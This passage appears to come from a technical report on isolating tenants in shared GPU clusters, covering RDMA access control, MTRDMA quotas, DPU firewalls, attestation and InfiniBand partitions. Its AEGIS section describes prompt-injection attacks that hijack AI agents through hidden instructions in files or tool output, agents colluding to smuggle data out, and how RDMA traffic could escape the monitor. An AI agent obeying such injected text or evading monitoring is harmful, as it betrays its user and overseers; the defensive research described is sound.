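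For this reason, Watson and colleagues had to run two systems side by side in the environment they set up at Isambard-AI for research on sensitive data such as medical records. Network policies separate the tenants' ordinary traffic, and the VNIs described earlier separate their RDMA traffic. Nothing in Kubernetes checks that the two match. If an operator forbids two projects to communicate but gives them the same VNI by mistake, the policy will look correct while the RDMA path stays open. A simpler precaution is to withhold the RDMA device from any pod that doesn't need it, since a process can't create a queue pair without opening the device.

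### The user-based firewall

Applications usually exchange the details of an RDMA connection over an ordinary network connection. An operator who controls that first connection can often control the RDMA connection that follows.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory enforces access on the host with a firewall that makes decisions by user. A conventional firewall, which filters by address and port, works badly on a shared cluster because the scheduler may place any user on any node and users choose their own port numbers. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) explains how the laboratory's firewall handles a new connection from node A to node B.

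1. The first packet reaches node B, where netfilter holds it and passes it to a daemon (a program that runs in the background).
2. The daemon asks a helper program on each node which user and groups own the process at that end.
3. The daemon allows the connection if both processes belong to the same user, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening process's primary group. Connections to ports below 1024, which ordinary users cannot open, are exempt, as are designated system accounts.
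4. If the daemon approves, netfilter records the connection and lets later packets through without another query. Otherwise node B drops the packet and notifies node A.

If the helpers take too long to respond, the daemon drops the packet, so a fault in the identity service blocks new connections. To share a service with colleagues, a user switches to the project's group before starting it. Other users don't need to change their programs.

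The slowdown comes almost entirely from opening new connections. In tests on a 10-gigabit network, Prout and colleagues found no perceptible difference in the time to send a large amount of data. A program that opened thousands of connections and sent one byte over each took about 90% longer, and the slowdown grew with eight or more threads. A training job opens its connections at the start and keeps them, so it should slow down little.

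The 2024 paper reports that the firewall controls most RDMA traffic, because most RDMA software uses a TCP connection for setup. However, the firewall does not cover programs that use InfiniBand's own connection manager, which can set up queue pairs without TCP. Prout and colleagues list direct InfiniBand communication among the few remaining ways for data to leak between users. The firewall should therefore prevent accidental connections, such as when two users' programs choose the same port, and stop most unmodified software. A user determined to reach another user's cooperating process can still write a program that avoids the firewall.

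The firewall also decides only once per connection. If an administrator later removes someone from a project group, netfilter keeps passing packets on that person's existing connections. Closing the TCP connection would not necessarily end their access either, because the queue pairs do not depend on it once the two sides have exchanged their details.

### MTRDMA: a check inside the tenant's process

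Tenants who share a network card can slow each other down without communicating. The card stores the state of active queue pairs and memory regions in a small on-chip memory, about 2 megabytes on NVIDIA's ConnectX-6. If one tenant creates too many queue pairs or memory regions, the card evicts the other tenants' entries and has to fetch them again from the host for each packet.

*MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this attack on a 100 Gb/s link. The victim had four queue pairs and a steady throughput of 91.5 Gb/s. A neighbour then opened 100 queue pairs and sent 512-byte messages over them. The victim's throughput fell to 63 Gb/s and then to 3.3 Gb/s, a loss of 96.4%. The two tenants together used only about 38 Gb/s, so a bandwidth limit would not have helped. The kernel allowed the attack because it does not track how much of the card's memory each tenant occupies.

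#### Why the check ends up in a library

MTRDMA limits how many queue pairs and memory regions each tenant may create. Wang and colleagues set four requirements for it. Tenants bring their own programs, which must run unmodified. The kernel, drivers and firmware must stay as they are, because operators have to retest them after every change. The system must work on ordinary network cards and must not interfere with RDMA transfers. The check also has to be fast and happen before the card commits memory to a new object, because software cannot evict the object afterwards.

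These conditions eliminate most places for a check.

- **The application.** Tenants would have to modify their programs.
- **The kernel.** Linux has security hooks for some RDMA operations, such as the use of partition keys, but none that authorises the creation of an individual queue pair. eBPF does not fill the gap, according to Wang and colleagues. A more general hook covers commands to any device file, but using it to refuse RDMA commands would take a custom security module, which they count as a kernel change.
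- **The network card.** Designs that put the check in hardware need special cards or additional chips.
- **A traffic scheduler.** Programs that share out bandwidth act only after the queue pairs exist. Under the same attack, the victim still lost 87.3% of its throughput with one such scheduler, Justitia, and 88.4% with another, PeRF.
- **A separate daemon.** A supervisor outside the tenant's process could approve each request, but each query takes 20 to 35 microseconds, compared with about 0.13 for a check inside the process. All tenants would also have to wait for the same daemon.

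That leaves libibverbs, the standard library programs use to issue RDMA commands. MTRDMA loads its own code in front of this library, inside the tenant's process, and rejects any request that exceeds a quota.

The argument against the daemon is the weakest of the five. Wang and colleagues accept that a daemon would meet all four requirements and reject it only for its speed. Creating a queue pair takes about 240 microseconds without any check, and took 276 on average with MTRDMA. Their test machine created at most about 5,000 queue pairs a second. If each check took 20 to 35 microseconds, a single daemon would be busy 10 to 18% of the time at that rate. An operator who could tolerate the delay would gain a check that the tenant cannot overwrite.

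#### Quotas and the kernel cap

A tenant can tamper with any code in its own process, so MTRDMA keeps the important records outside it. A management daemon identifies each process once, when the process starts, using credentials and a cgroup that the kernel verifies. The daemon also writes the quotas into shared memory that tenants can read but not change. Each tenant's usage counters must stay writable because code in the tenant's process updates them.

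The kernel backs up the quotas with a cap, enforced through a cgroup, that a tenant cannot exceed even by evading the library. The cap is too crude to use alone because it counts queue pairs, memory regions and other RDMA objects together. With a cap of 20 objects, a tenant running HERD, a database that uses RDMA, could create only 13 of the 1,000 memory regions it needed. A cap of 1,000 would let the database run but would also let an attacker open 100 queue pairs.

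With the quotas in place, the attack failed. In a second run, the victim's bandwidth fell from 91.52 to 5.00 Gb/s without MTRDMA but stayed at 91.45 Gb/s with it. A similar attack with 16,384 small memory regions cut a victim's bandwidth from 90.40 to 21.40 Gb/s, and a quota of 64 regions restored it to 90.29 Gb/s. When there was no attack, bandwidth with MTRDMA stayed within 1% of normal.

Wang and colleagues also tried to bypass MTRDMA. An unregistered process could not open the RDMA device. A registered tenant that called the original library functions directly created all 100 queue pairs it requested when there was no kernel cap, and nine when the cap was 20 objects. The usage counters showed zero in both cases. The daemon, which compares the counters with the kernel's records, corrected such differences within about a second. A tenant could also forge another tenant's counter to make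 that tenant's next request fail, and could repeat this after each correction.

#### What it leaves open

Wang and colleagues describe MTRDMA as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary. It counts objects but does not check what a tenant sends or which machines it connects to. It also can't close a queue pair that is already open. When the researchers lowered a tenant's quota from six to five, all six queue pairs stayed open and only new requests failed. To close them, an operator has to end the tenant's process.

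Some virtual machines have direct access to a network card. Their setup commands go from the guest's operating system to the card without passing through any software on the host, so MTRDMA has no enforcement point for them.

MTRDMA's quotas look more useful for a node that hosts many small services than for a large training job. They protect tenants only if the total number of queue pairs stays below the level at which the card's memory overflows, which is between 50 and 100 per port on the ConnectX-6. A process with one queue pair for each of 100 peers could use up that allowance alone. Large training jobs also often have their nodes to themselves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, gives each compute node to one user at a time, so no user shares a node with a hostile neighbour, even without quotas.

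### AEGIS: from monitoring to containment

MTRDMA and the user-based firewall check a request when it arrives. SP 800-207 also calls for monitoring during a session. AEGIS, a system from Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, applies that idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose the next step, such as opening a file or submitting a job.

An agent usually runs with its user's full rights. An attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in a data file or a tool's output, a technique called prompt injection. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) points out that a file permission check or a scheduler record can't show whether the user requested an action or the agent took it because of hostile text in a log. The action runs under the same account either way. In *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), Li, Niu and colleagues therefore have AEGIS compare an agent's behaviour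 with its task.

1. Before the job starts, AEGIS creates a profile of what the agent may do: which files it may read, which servers it may contact, which programs it may start and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job number.
2. On each node, eBPF programs record six kinds of system call, which cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to other machines, sending data and starting programs.
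3. Once a second, a collector on the node signs a summary of these records and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing to a file that another reads shortly afterwards.
5. If the agent has broken a rule, AEGIS responds through Slurm. Depending on the severity, it slows the job down, withdraws its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes the user's credentials.

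In SP 800-207's terms, the verifier is the policy engine, and the component that sends orders to Slurm is the policy administrator. The eBPF programs supply information but do not block anything, so a forbidden file open succeeds and the response comes afterward.

#### Detection results

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions placed in a temporary directory on the same node, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all four in each of three trials. The median delay was about half a second because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. With reports every 10 seconds, the delay rose to 5 seconds.

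In a separate simulation, the team switched off parts of the verifier. AEGIS has an optional list of signatures, or known patterns of injected instructions. It detected all four attacks with this list but missed the compromised tool without it. Removing any one of three other checks also made it miss exactly one attack, and a profile that only restricted file paths detected none. Each check therefore caught the attack that matched it, so the simulation gives little evidence about attacks the designers did not anticipate. In the test on real hardware, the compromised tool also broke rules on files and network use, so detecting this kind of attack does not always require a signature.

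AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. The hardware test used a single node, and the figures for larger systems, such as 4% overhead with 500 agents, come from simulation. In tests that did nothing but access files, monitoring made opening files take 24% longer and reading them 28% longer. Ordinary programs should slow down much less.

The delay is a more serious limit than the overhead. The agents in the hardware test sent out at most a few hundred bytes before AEGIS detected them, because the attacks involved little data, but a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 625 megabytes in half a second. The detection times also exclude the time Slurm takes to act on the order.

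None of the four attacks used RDMA, and AEGIS would have little evidence of one that did. Its hooks could record that an agent opened the network card's device file, and a profile could forbid that. But the profile couldn't forbid it for an agent whose task requires RDMA, and the byte counts don't include RDMA transfers. A hijacked agent could therefore use RDMA to send data to a cooperating process on another node, and the verifier would have to catch that process when it sent the data out of the cluster by ordinary means.

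### Root access and container escapes

All of these systems run on the machine they restrict, so anyone with root access to the node can delete netfilter rules, unload eBPF programs, raise a cgroup's cap or replace kernel modules. Li and colleagues assume that each node's kernel and collector are trustworthy, and Wang and colleagues assume the same of the kernel and their management daemon.

An intruder with root may also send false information to other nodes. MIT's user-based firewall on node B relies on the helper on node A to identify the connecting user. Only root can run that helper, which keeps ordinary users from giving false answers. But an intruder with root on node A could name any user and connect to that user's processes across the cluster. In AEGIS, the central verifier sends random challenges to the nodes, so it could detect a collector that stopped responding. An intruder who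 kept the collector running and gave it harmless records to sign would be harder to detect.

Containers are supposed to keep users away from root on the node, but they share its kernel and need privileged software to start. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, runs some of its setup steps with elevated rights. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes a flaw in these steps, CVE-2025-23266 (severity 9.0 out of 10), that allowed an attacker to escape from a container and run code with elevated rights. AWS lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results in *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* and tells customers to install an updated version.

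The update fixes that flaw, but the arrangement that made it dangerous is common in GPU clusters. Privileged software on the host has to process a container supplied by the tenant before the tenant's program starts. An error in that software can give a tenant control of the node and every check that runs on it. Operators can reduce the risk by installing updates quickly and refusing containers that request unusual privileges. They can also give each node to one tenant at a time, so that an escape does not immediately expose another tenant's memory.

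A bare-metal tenant doesn't need an escape because it already has root access to the host. An agent on the host can still help a cooperative tenant catch a hijacked program or a misconfigured job. But a check meant to restrain the tenant has to run somewhere the host's root account does not control, such as a separate processor on the network card.

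## DPUs and managed network cards as enforcement points

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. The operator can manage it over a separate cable. A firewall rule on the DPU can therefore stay in force even when a tenant has root access to the host, and it applies to every packet that enters or leaves the node through that card.

A DPU or managed network card works as an enforcement point only if the host cannot reconfigure it and the node has no other way to exchange data with its neighbours. The operator has to change settings to prevent the host from reconfiguring the card. A typical GPU node also has several network cards as well as NVLink, so a single DPU covers only part of its traffic.

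### Who controls a BlueField card

NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs combine network hardware with Arm processor cores that run Linux. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run the DPUs.

| | NIC mode | DPU mode | Zero Trust mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm cores | Inactive on BlueField-3 | Control the network hardware | Control the network hardware |
| Status of the host | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |
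| Firmware updates from the host | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Mode changes from the host | Possible unless locked | Possible unless locked | Blocked |
| Default on | SuperNICs | DPUs | No product |

In NIC mode, a BlueField-3 card behaves like an ordinary network card and runs no operator software that could apply a policy. In DPU mode, the host's traffic goes through a virtual switch that the card's Arm cores control, so the operator can apply a policy there. However, an administrator on the host can still update the card's firmware and, by default, can return the card to NIC mode with one command and a restart. A bare-metal tenant could remove the operator's firewall this way.

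Zero Trust mode is a stricter version of DPU mode. The host can no longer install firmware, take ownership of the network port, read the hardware counters or use the card's tracing tools. It also loses RShim, a channel through which a trusted host can load a new operating system onto the card. The tenant can still use the network interface and RDMA, but may need the operator's help to find out why a job's traffic is slow.

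Only the operator can lift these restrictions, through the Arm cores or the card's own management controller. However, each restriction is a separate setting, so an operator can turn on Zero Trust mode and still leave one off by mistake.

### From a policy decision to a packet

NVIDIA publishes instructions for running a cluster in this mode. *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) uses the DPU as a barrier between an untrusted host and the network, and manages the DPUs from a Kubernetes cluster on separate machines. *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) uses the same mode to give bare-metal machines virtual private networks.

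Suppose the scheduler assigns a node to a tenant whose job may reach one storage server and nothing else on the front-end network.

1. The policy administrator translates the decision into network terms: this node's address may connect to that server's address on a particular port.
2. The Kubernetes control plane sends the configuration to the DPU's out-of-band port, a 1-gigabit link that carries no tenant traffic.
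3. A program on the Arm cores sets up a table in the card's network hardware. NVIDIA's *DOCA Flow* describes the programming library for this. Each table entry specifies which packets it matches, whether to count them or limit their rate, and where to send them. An entry can also drop them.
4. The first packet of a new connection matches no entry, so the hardware passes it to the Arm cores. The program there compares it with the policy. If the policy allows the connection, the program adds an entry to the table and forwards the packet.
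5. Later packets match the new entry, and the hardware forwards them without involving the Arm cores.

The Arm cores are too slow to examine every packet at full network speed, so the table stores their earlier decisions. Unlike the Slingshot driver, the card stays on the path for the whole session. If the program deletes an entry, the next packet goes back to the Arm cores for a new decision. If an operator changes the stored policy but the program doesn't update the table, existing connections continue under the old rule.

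At startup, the card also blocks the host's network access until the virtual switch has loaded its default rules. NVIDIA lets an operator keep a standby copy of the packet-processing program, which takes over if the active copy crashes.

The same library can run on the host instead of the DPU. A tenant with root access could then delete the table, so an auditor needs to check where the program runs as well as which rules it applies.

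### RDMA traffic on the card

DOCA Flow can match network addresses, port numbers, VLAN tags and several kinds of tunnel. This is enough for ordinary traffic but coarse for RDMA over Ethernet, where every connection uses the same destination port. A rule can therefore stop node 12 from reaching node 700, but it can't separate two jobs that run on node 700 under one address.

*JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which an operator wants to let a remote machine read a region of memory but not write to it. Reads and writes use the same addresses and ports, so a conventional rule has to allow both or block both.

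The network hardware can also match fields deeper in the packet. NVIDIA's *Matching RoCE IB BTH opcode/dest_qp* (2024) describes rules that match the RDMA operation type and the destination queue pair number. These rules work only for the current version of RDMA over Ethernet, not for InfiniBand. InfiniBand cards can check partition keys instead, but the network's central manager assigns those keys.

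JANUS also checks the memory address and the messages that open or close a connection. It runs on BlueField-3 cards, where a group of small processor cores compares every packet with the rules, working in parallel, while the separate Arm cores receive policy updates from a central controller. Chen and colleagues loaded 300,000 rules onto the cards and connected two servers by a 200-gigabit link. They compared JANUS with a system that checks RDMA in host software and another that uses a programmable switch.

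| Where the check runs | Training traffic (Gb/s) | Small database requests (Gb/s) | Delay for training traffic (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 197 | 121 | 3.64 |
| DPU (JANUS) | 195 | 102 | 4.33 |
| Switch (Bedrock) | 198 | 19.2 | 7.06 |
| Host software (FreeFlow) | 24.6 | 11.81 | 64.93 |

The delays are 99th-percentile values, so 99% of packets took no longer. The DPU check reduced throughput by 1% for training traffic, which consists mostly of large packets, and by 16% for small database requests. The switch was slower to respond because traffic between two processes on the same host had to travel out to the switch and back. These results suggest that the overhead of per-packet checks is acceptable on a training network, but BlueField-4 runs at 800 gigabits per second, four times the speed of the test.

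JANUS can also end an open connection. When the researchers added 100 rules to block traffic in progress, the cards switched to the new table all at once and the traffic stopped. An operator could use this to cut off a job that has lost its permission without waiting for its processes to exit.

#### What the rules cannot match

An RDMA packet contains a queue pair number but no user name or job number. The queue pair number doesn't exist until a process creates the queue pair, so the policy administrator has to learn then which job owns it. JANUS reads these numbers from the messages of RDMA's connection manager. Many programs exchange them over an ordinary TCP connection instead, and for those the operator would need another source, such as software that creates queue pairs on the tenant's behalf.

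JANUS also does not check the remote key, so the card will let packets through if a tenant steals a key and uses it from an address and queue pair that the rules allow. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) suggests running storage software on the DPU to issue short-lived keys for each tenant, which would make a stolen key less useful.

Detailed rules are also easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues describe one of their example rules as allowing a particular node to read a memory range, but the printed rule has the action "deny". They suggest using existing network verification software to find conflicts before a policy reaches the cards.

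### The back-end network and BlueField Astra

Cloud providers mostly use DPUs on the front-end network. Back-end traffic goes through separate cards, which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs. Software on the host has traditionally configured these cards, so a bare-metal tenant could have full control of the cards that carry training traffic even if it cannot change any firewall rules on the front-end network.

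Zero Trust mode does not close this gap on most nodes. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the tool that restricts the host, works only on BlueField devices, not on the ConnectX cards that many nodes use for the back-end network. BlueField-3 SuperNICs have Arm cores, but they ship in NIC mode with those cores switched off. Operators can turn the cores on, but NVIDIA says that NIC mode uses less power and improves network performance.

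BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, puts the back-end network cards under the DPU's control. Astra is part of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. A dedicated connection links the BlueField-4 DPU in each compute tray to the tray's ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. The operator sends policies to the DPU's out-of-band port, and the DPU programs them into the SuperNICs without going through the host.

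Training traffic still flows directly through the SuperNICs, and the DPU handles only the rules, so the DPU does not become a bottleneck. In SP 800-207 terms, the DPU acts as a local policy administrator for the back-end network, and each SuperNIC is an enforcement point.

NVIDIA claims that tenants can use the SuperNICs to move data but cannot view or change how the operator has configured them, even if the tenants fully control the host. It also says that, for the first time, the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the node. That does not include NVLink traffic, which bypasses the network cards.

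NVIDIA is less specific about the rules. In a later post on its security software, it describes layer 4 firewalls for front-end and back-end traffic, which filter by address and port and track connections. Such a firewall could keep two tenants' nodes apart, but it would not distinguish a read from a write. An operator who wanted rules like those of JANUS would need to know whether the ConnectX-9 can apply them at full speed, but NVIDIA's Astra announcement gives no measurements.

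Astra also requires new hardware. NVIDIA's datasheet limits it to "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards, and older nodes lack the connections between the DPU and the SuperNICs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU* reported in 2025 that BlueField-4 would first appear in Vera Rubin racks in 2026. NVIDIA claims that Astra protects the back-end network, and the design is plausible, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no independent test of its isolation and no public account of a deployment by a named cloud provider.

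### Checking a connection when it opens

An operator can also control who may open an RDMA connection without filtering individual packets. He, Wang and colleagues (2020) built such a system, *MasQ*, for virtual machines in a private cloud network. They reasoned that all RDMA communication needs at least one queue pair, so software that controls queue pairs can apply the network's security rules.

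MasQ gives each virtual machine a virtual RDMA device. When a program in the machine requests a queue pair, software outside the machine can apply the tenant's rules before it sets up the real queue pair on the card. The program then sends and receives data directly through the hardware. MasQ does no work during a transfer, so it makes sense that He et al. report almost the same data speed as on bare metal.

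This approach suits the decision point better than packet rules do, because the software outside the virtual machine can identify the tenant directly instead of inferring it from a queue pair number. A bare-metal node has no hypervisor to host such software, but a DPU could run it on its Arm cores. The same arrangement could help with virtual machines that access a network card directly, for which Wang and colleagues found no enforcement point on the host.

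Chen and colleagues object that MasQ does not inspect packets after approving a queue pair, so an attacker who passes the check could forge packet headers to hijack another connection. This matters most when tenants have root access, because they can build packets by hand. It matters less for an operator who mainly wants to revoke a job's permission, because software that controls the queue pairs can put an open one into an error state, and the card then stops using it.

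Cloud companies have continued to develop RDMA for private networks. *Jakiro*, a design that cites MasQ, puts RDMA and ordinary TCP traffic behind one virtual network card so both can use the private network's features. Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, sells a service called vRDMA. According to an article on BestHub, vRDMA roughly halves some delays in running large language models compared with TCP through the kernel. The article also links the service to research accepted at the SIGCOMM 2025 networking conference. These figures show commercial interest in RDMA for shared clouds, but not when vRDMA checks a tenant's permission or what happens to open connections after an operator revokes it.

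### Encryption and inspection at full speed

Address and queue pair rules use only a packet's headers. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) tested whether a card could also process a packet's contents without slowing the network. They built an open-source RDMA card on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure, and ran it in a cluster with 100-gigabit links. The card exchanged data with commercial network cards and reached the full speed of the link.

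In one experiment, Heer and colleagues added AES encryption to the card. The encryption kept up with the 100-gigabit link and added only ten clock cycles to each packet's delay. They give this delay as 25 nanoseconds, but at the card's stated clock speed of 250 MHz it would be 40. Either figure is negligible next to a network delay of several microseconds. A server processor using all 16 cores encrypted about 29 gigabits per second, even with very large transfers.

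The experiment shows that the encryption is fast, but not that the design is secure. It uses AES in ECB mode, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks of data produce identical encrypted blocks and reveal patterns. ECB also gives the receiver no way to detect tampering. The two machines exchange keys while setting up the connection. If host software handles that exchange, the encryption protects against someone listening on the network but not against an intruder who controls the host.

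In another experiment, a small neural network on the card scanned RDMA traffic for malicious programs. It recognised 97.83% of packets that consisted entirely of such programs and 89.35% of those embedded in larger messages. The inspection ran alongside normal packet processing and caused no measurable slowdown.

The card flags a suspicious packet but does not block it. Software on the host receives the warning and decides what to do, so enforcement depends on a machine that an attacker may already control. The researchers also trained the neural network to tell malware from tables, images and text files. An attacker who copied a model's weights over RDMA would send no malware for this detector to find.

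Commercial DPUs have encryption hardware too. NVIDIA says that its cards can inspect, encrypt and filter traffic without affecting AI workloads. But Heer and colleagues say, based on earlier research and their own initial tests, that the encryption hardware in existing BlueField cards cannot keep up with the cards' full network speed. An operator should measure encryption speed on its own cards before requiring encryption for training traffic.

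### Cards from AWS and Google

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs its own network cards as part of a system called Nitro. *A Cloud Optimized Transport Protocol for Elastic and Scalable HPC* (2020), by AWS engineers, explains that a separate InfiniBand network for scientific computing would have been too expensive for a cloud and difficult to expand or change. AWS therefore developed a protocol that spreads each machine's traffic over many routes through its ordinary data centre network, and put it on the Nitro card.

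Programs bypass the host's kernel to reach the card, as RDMA programs do, but AWS controls the card, not the tenant. AWS had therefore put the fast network under the provider's control several years before NVIDIA announced Astra. The paper is AWS's own account and is mainly about performance, so it offers little evidence about how well the card resists a hostile tenant.

The Google paper *1RMA* (Akella, Singhvi and colleagues, 2020) argues that standard RDMA suits shared data centres badly because it depends on connections and builds complicated policies into the hardware. The card it describes handles each memory operation independently. That would remove one difficulty for access control, since no queue pair could stay open for weeks after a single check, but programs written for standard RDMA would need new software to use the card.

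### Attacks on the card and attestation

NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the security policies on a BlueField card, even from a compromised host. Chen and colleagues do not test this claim for JANUS, because they assume that the DPU is trustworthy. The assumption is reasonable for a study of packet rules, but an operator who relies on the card has to examine it.

The card's management controller is an obvious target. It works even when the card's Arm cores are off, just as the controller on a node's motherboard works when the node's main processors are off. NVIDIA documents a request to this controller that turns off Zero Trust mode after a power cycle. Anyone with the controller's password and access to the management network can therefore return control of the card to the host.

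In the 2026 deployment guide, NVIDIA tells operators to set the same root password on the management controllers of all the DPUs that its software will manage, so an intruder who finds the password on one machine could use it to spread such an attack to every card. The guide also prints the factory default password, which the operator has to replace. Its example commands skip the check of the controller's security certificate, so an operator who copied them into everyday scripts could send the password to an impostor.

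The controller and the card's Arm cores share one 1-gigabit link and sit on the same section of the management network. A compromised program on the Arm cores may therefore be able to contact the controllers of other cards. In the guide's design, a firewall surrounds the management network and administrators enter through a single machine. This keeps outsiders away, but the cards are already inside the firewall. Putting each card on its own network segment, or using switch rules that let it communicate only with its manager, would limit the damage.

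The card also runs a lot of its own software, including Linux, containers and programs that process packets from tenants, any of which may contain flaws. Moving a check from the host to the card protects it from the host's flaws but exposes it to the card's. Tenants can also overload the hardware without breaking into it. Wang and colleagues, citing *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), note that researchers have reproduced the queue pair attack described earlier with containers sharing a BlueField-3. A packet filter would not prevent that attack, because the attacker needs only connections that the rules allow.

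#### A card that reads the host's memory

A compromised card may be able to read the host's memory as well as change firewall rules. NVIDIA's Argus service runs on the DPU and reads parts of the host's memory to find out which programs are running, without the tenant having to install anything. It identifies the host's Linux kernel version, works out where that version stores its list of processes, and reports unexpected programs or network connections.

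Argus could give the policy engine information that packet headers lack, such as which process opened a connection. DOCA also includes a storage service that combines this information with file permissions. But Argus relies on records in the host's memory, which an intruder with root access can alter, for example by removing a process from the kernel's list. Argus would keep running, as NVIDIA claims, but some of the records it reads could be false.

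An attacker who took over the DPU might be able to use the same access to read the tenant's passwords, training data or model weights from host memory without running any program on the host. Tenants who rent a bare-metal machine to keep their data away from the cloud provider therefore have to trust the DPU too.

#### What attestation can establish

Attestation lets an operator check which software a card has started. As the card boots, each piece of software computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and a protected part of the card stores the results. A verifier elsewhere sends the card a random number. The card signs the number and the fingerprints with a key that its software cannot read, and the verifier compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

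NVIDIA describes BlueField as attestable, which means it can take part in such a check. The operator still has to run the verifier and act on its results. The scheduler could keep jobs off a node until its DPU passes, and the policy administrator could withhold network permissions from a card that fails. With Astra, the operator would want the same assurance about each SuperNIC, since those cards enforce the back-end rules.

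A successful check confirms what the card loaded at startup, but an attacker may have exploited a flaw since then. It also doesn't show that the current firewall rules are correct, unless the operator has the card report those too.

A card that passes attestation still depends on its manufacturer. In many clusters, NVIDIA supplies the GPUs, the DPUs, the back-end cards and the firmware for all of them. If NVIDIA released faulty firmware, every card could pass attestation with the same flaw, because the verifier would list that firmware as approved. An attacker who stole NVIDIA's signing keys could do even more harm. Operators can test updates on a few nodes first and also enforce the most important rules on the switch at the other end of the cable, preferably under different administrator credentials.

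## Switches and fabric managers as enforcement points

Every packet between two nodes on the back-end network crosses at least one switch. Even a tenant with root access to a node has no account on the switch that node connects to. A switch port is therefore one of the hardest enforcement points for a tenant to tamper with or avoid.

A switch has little information to base a decision on. It can determine which port a packet arrived on and read the addresses and labels in its header, but these do not identify a user, a process or, on most switches, a memory region. Traffic that stays inside a node never reaches the switch, nor does traffic between nodes that goes through separate NVLink switches.

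Oracle's bare-metal cloud is a good test of what switches can enforce. Its back-end networks use both Ethernet and InfiniBand, which need very different protection.

### Admission to an Ethernet port

Oracle built its first large GPU clusters on RDMA over Ethernet, partly because many security tools for Ethernet already existed. One of them is 802.1X, a login standard that offices also use to keep strangers' laptops off the network. Until a machine authenticates, its switch port carries only login messages.

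A new machine joins the back-end network as follows.

1. The customer creates the machine inside a compute cluster, a group of machines that share a back-end network. Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes* notes that RDMA does not work on machines created outside one.
2. A helper program on the machine manages a client certificate that has an expiry date. A standard Linux login program presents the certificate to the switch. According to Oracle's *Enabling GPU metrics with the OCA HPC plugin*, each RDMA interface has its own copy of the login program.
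3. An authentication system checks the login. It is not on the back-end network, so a tenant cannot attack it from there.
4. The switch opens the port with settings for the cluster to which Oracle's control plane has assigned the machine.

In SP 800-207 terms, the control plane is the policy engine, the systems that check the certificate and configure the port act as the policy administrator, and the port is the enforcement point.

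The login program runs on the tenant's machine. The tenant could delete it but would eventually lose access to the network, whereas deleting a host firewall would remove a restriction. Because certificates expire, the operator can regularly refuse a machine. The machine can renew its login in the background without interrupting a training job.

The certificate identifies a machine, so anyone who controls that machine has its network access. Oracle does not say whether a switch would accept a stolen certificate on a different port.

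### Partition keys on InfiniBand

Oracle added InfiniBand for its GB200 machines. InfiniBand's designers intended it for supercomputers, where many people share a machine but one organisation runs it and trusts its users not to attack it. InfiniBand has no equivalent of the 802.1X login.

A program called the subnet manager controls an InfiniBand network. It discovers the switches and cards, gives each card an address and writes the tables that direct traffic. To do this, it has to exchange messages with every card over the network it controls. These messages use a reserved queue pair and a reserved lane on each link, so there is some logical separation between control messages and data, as SP 800-207 requires. But both travel over the same cables, including those connected to tenants' cards.

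Oracle keeps its customers apart with partitions, which resemble VLANs on Ethernet. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, which allows about 32,000 partitions on one network. The remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members.

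NVIDIA (2025) describes the mechanism in *InfiniBand: Security Overview and Guidelines*, and Oracle explains how it fits into the life of a rented machine.

1. When a customer creates a cluster, Oracle's control plane reserves a partition key for it.
2. When the control plane adds a machine to the cluster, it sends the subnet manager the GUIDs of the machine's network cards. A GUID is a 64-bit hardware identifier.
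3. The subnet manager writes the partition key into a table on each card and into another on the switch port at the other end of the cable.
4. A program on the machine opens a connection by choosing an entry in the card's table. It cannot supply a key of its own.
5. The switch compares the key in each packet with the port's table when the packet arrives from a node, and again when it leaves for another node. The receiving card checks it too. If a switch finds a mismatch, it drops the packet and notifies the subnet manager, and Oracle's staff receive an alert.
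6. When the customer gives up the machine, the control plane removes its GUIDs from the partition and the subnet manager updates the tables. The control plane also regularly compares its own records with the subnet manager's to find discrepancies.

Since the switch checks every packet, removing a machine from a partition should also cut off its open queue pairs. This is an advantage over checks that run only when a connection opens, such as the user-based firewall's. Slingshot switches can do the same with VNIs.

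NVIDIA describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens that play no part in encryption, and a partition key is not a secret. If the switch checks partition keys, a tenant who guesses another customer's key gains nothing, because the tenant's own switch port drops packets that carry it. NVIDIA makes this check optional, and without it only the network cards check keys. Oracle uses both the switch and card checks. Its cards accept only firmware with a valid signature, so a tenant with root access cannot install a version that ignores the card's partition key table.

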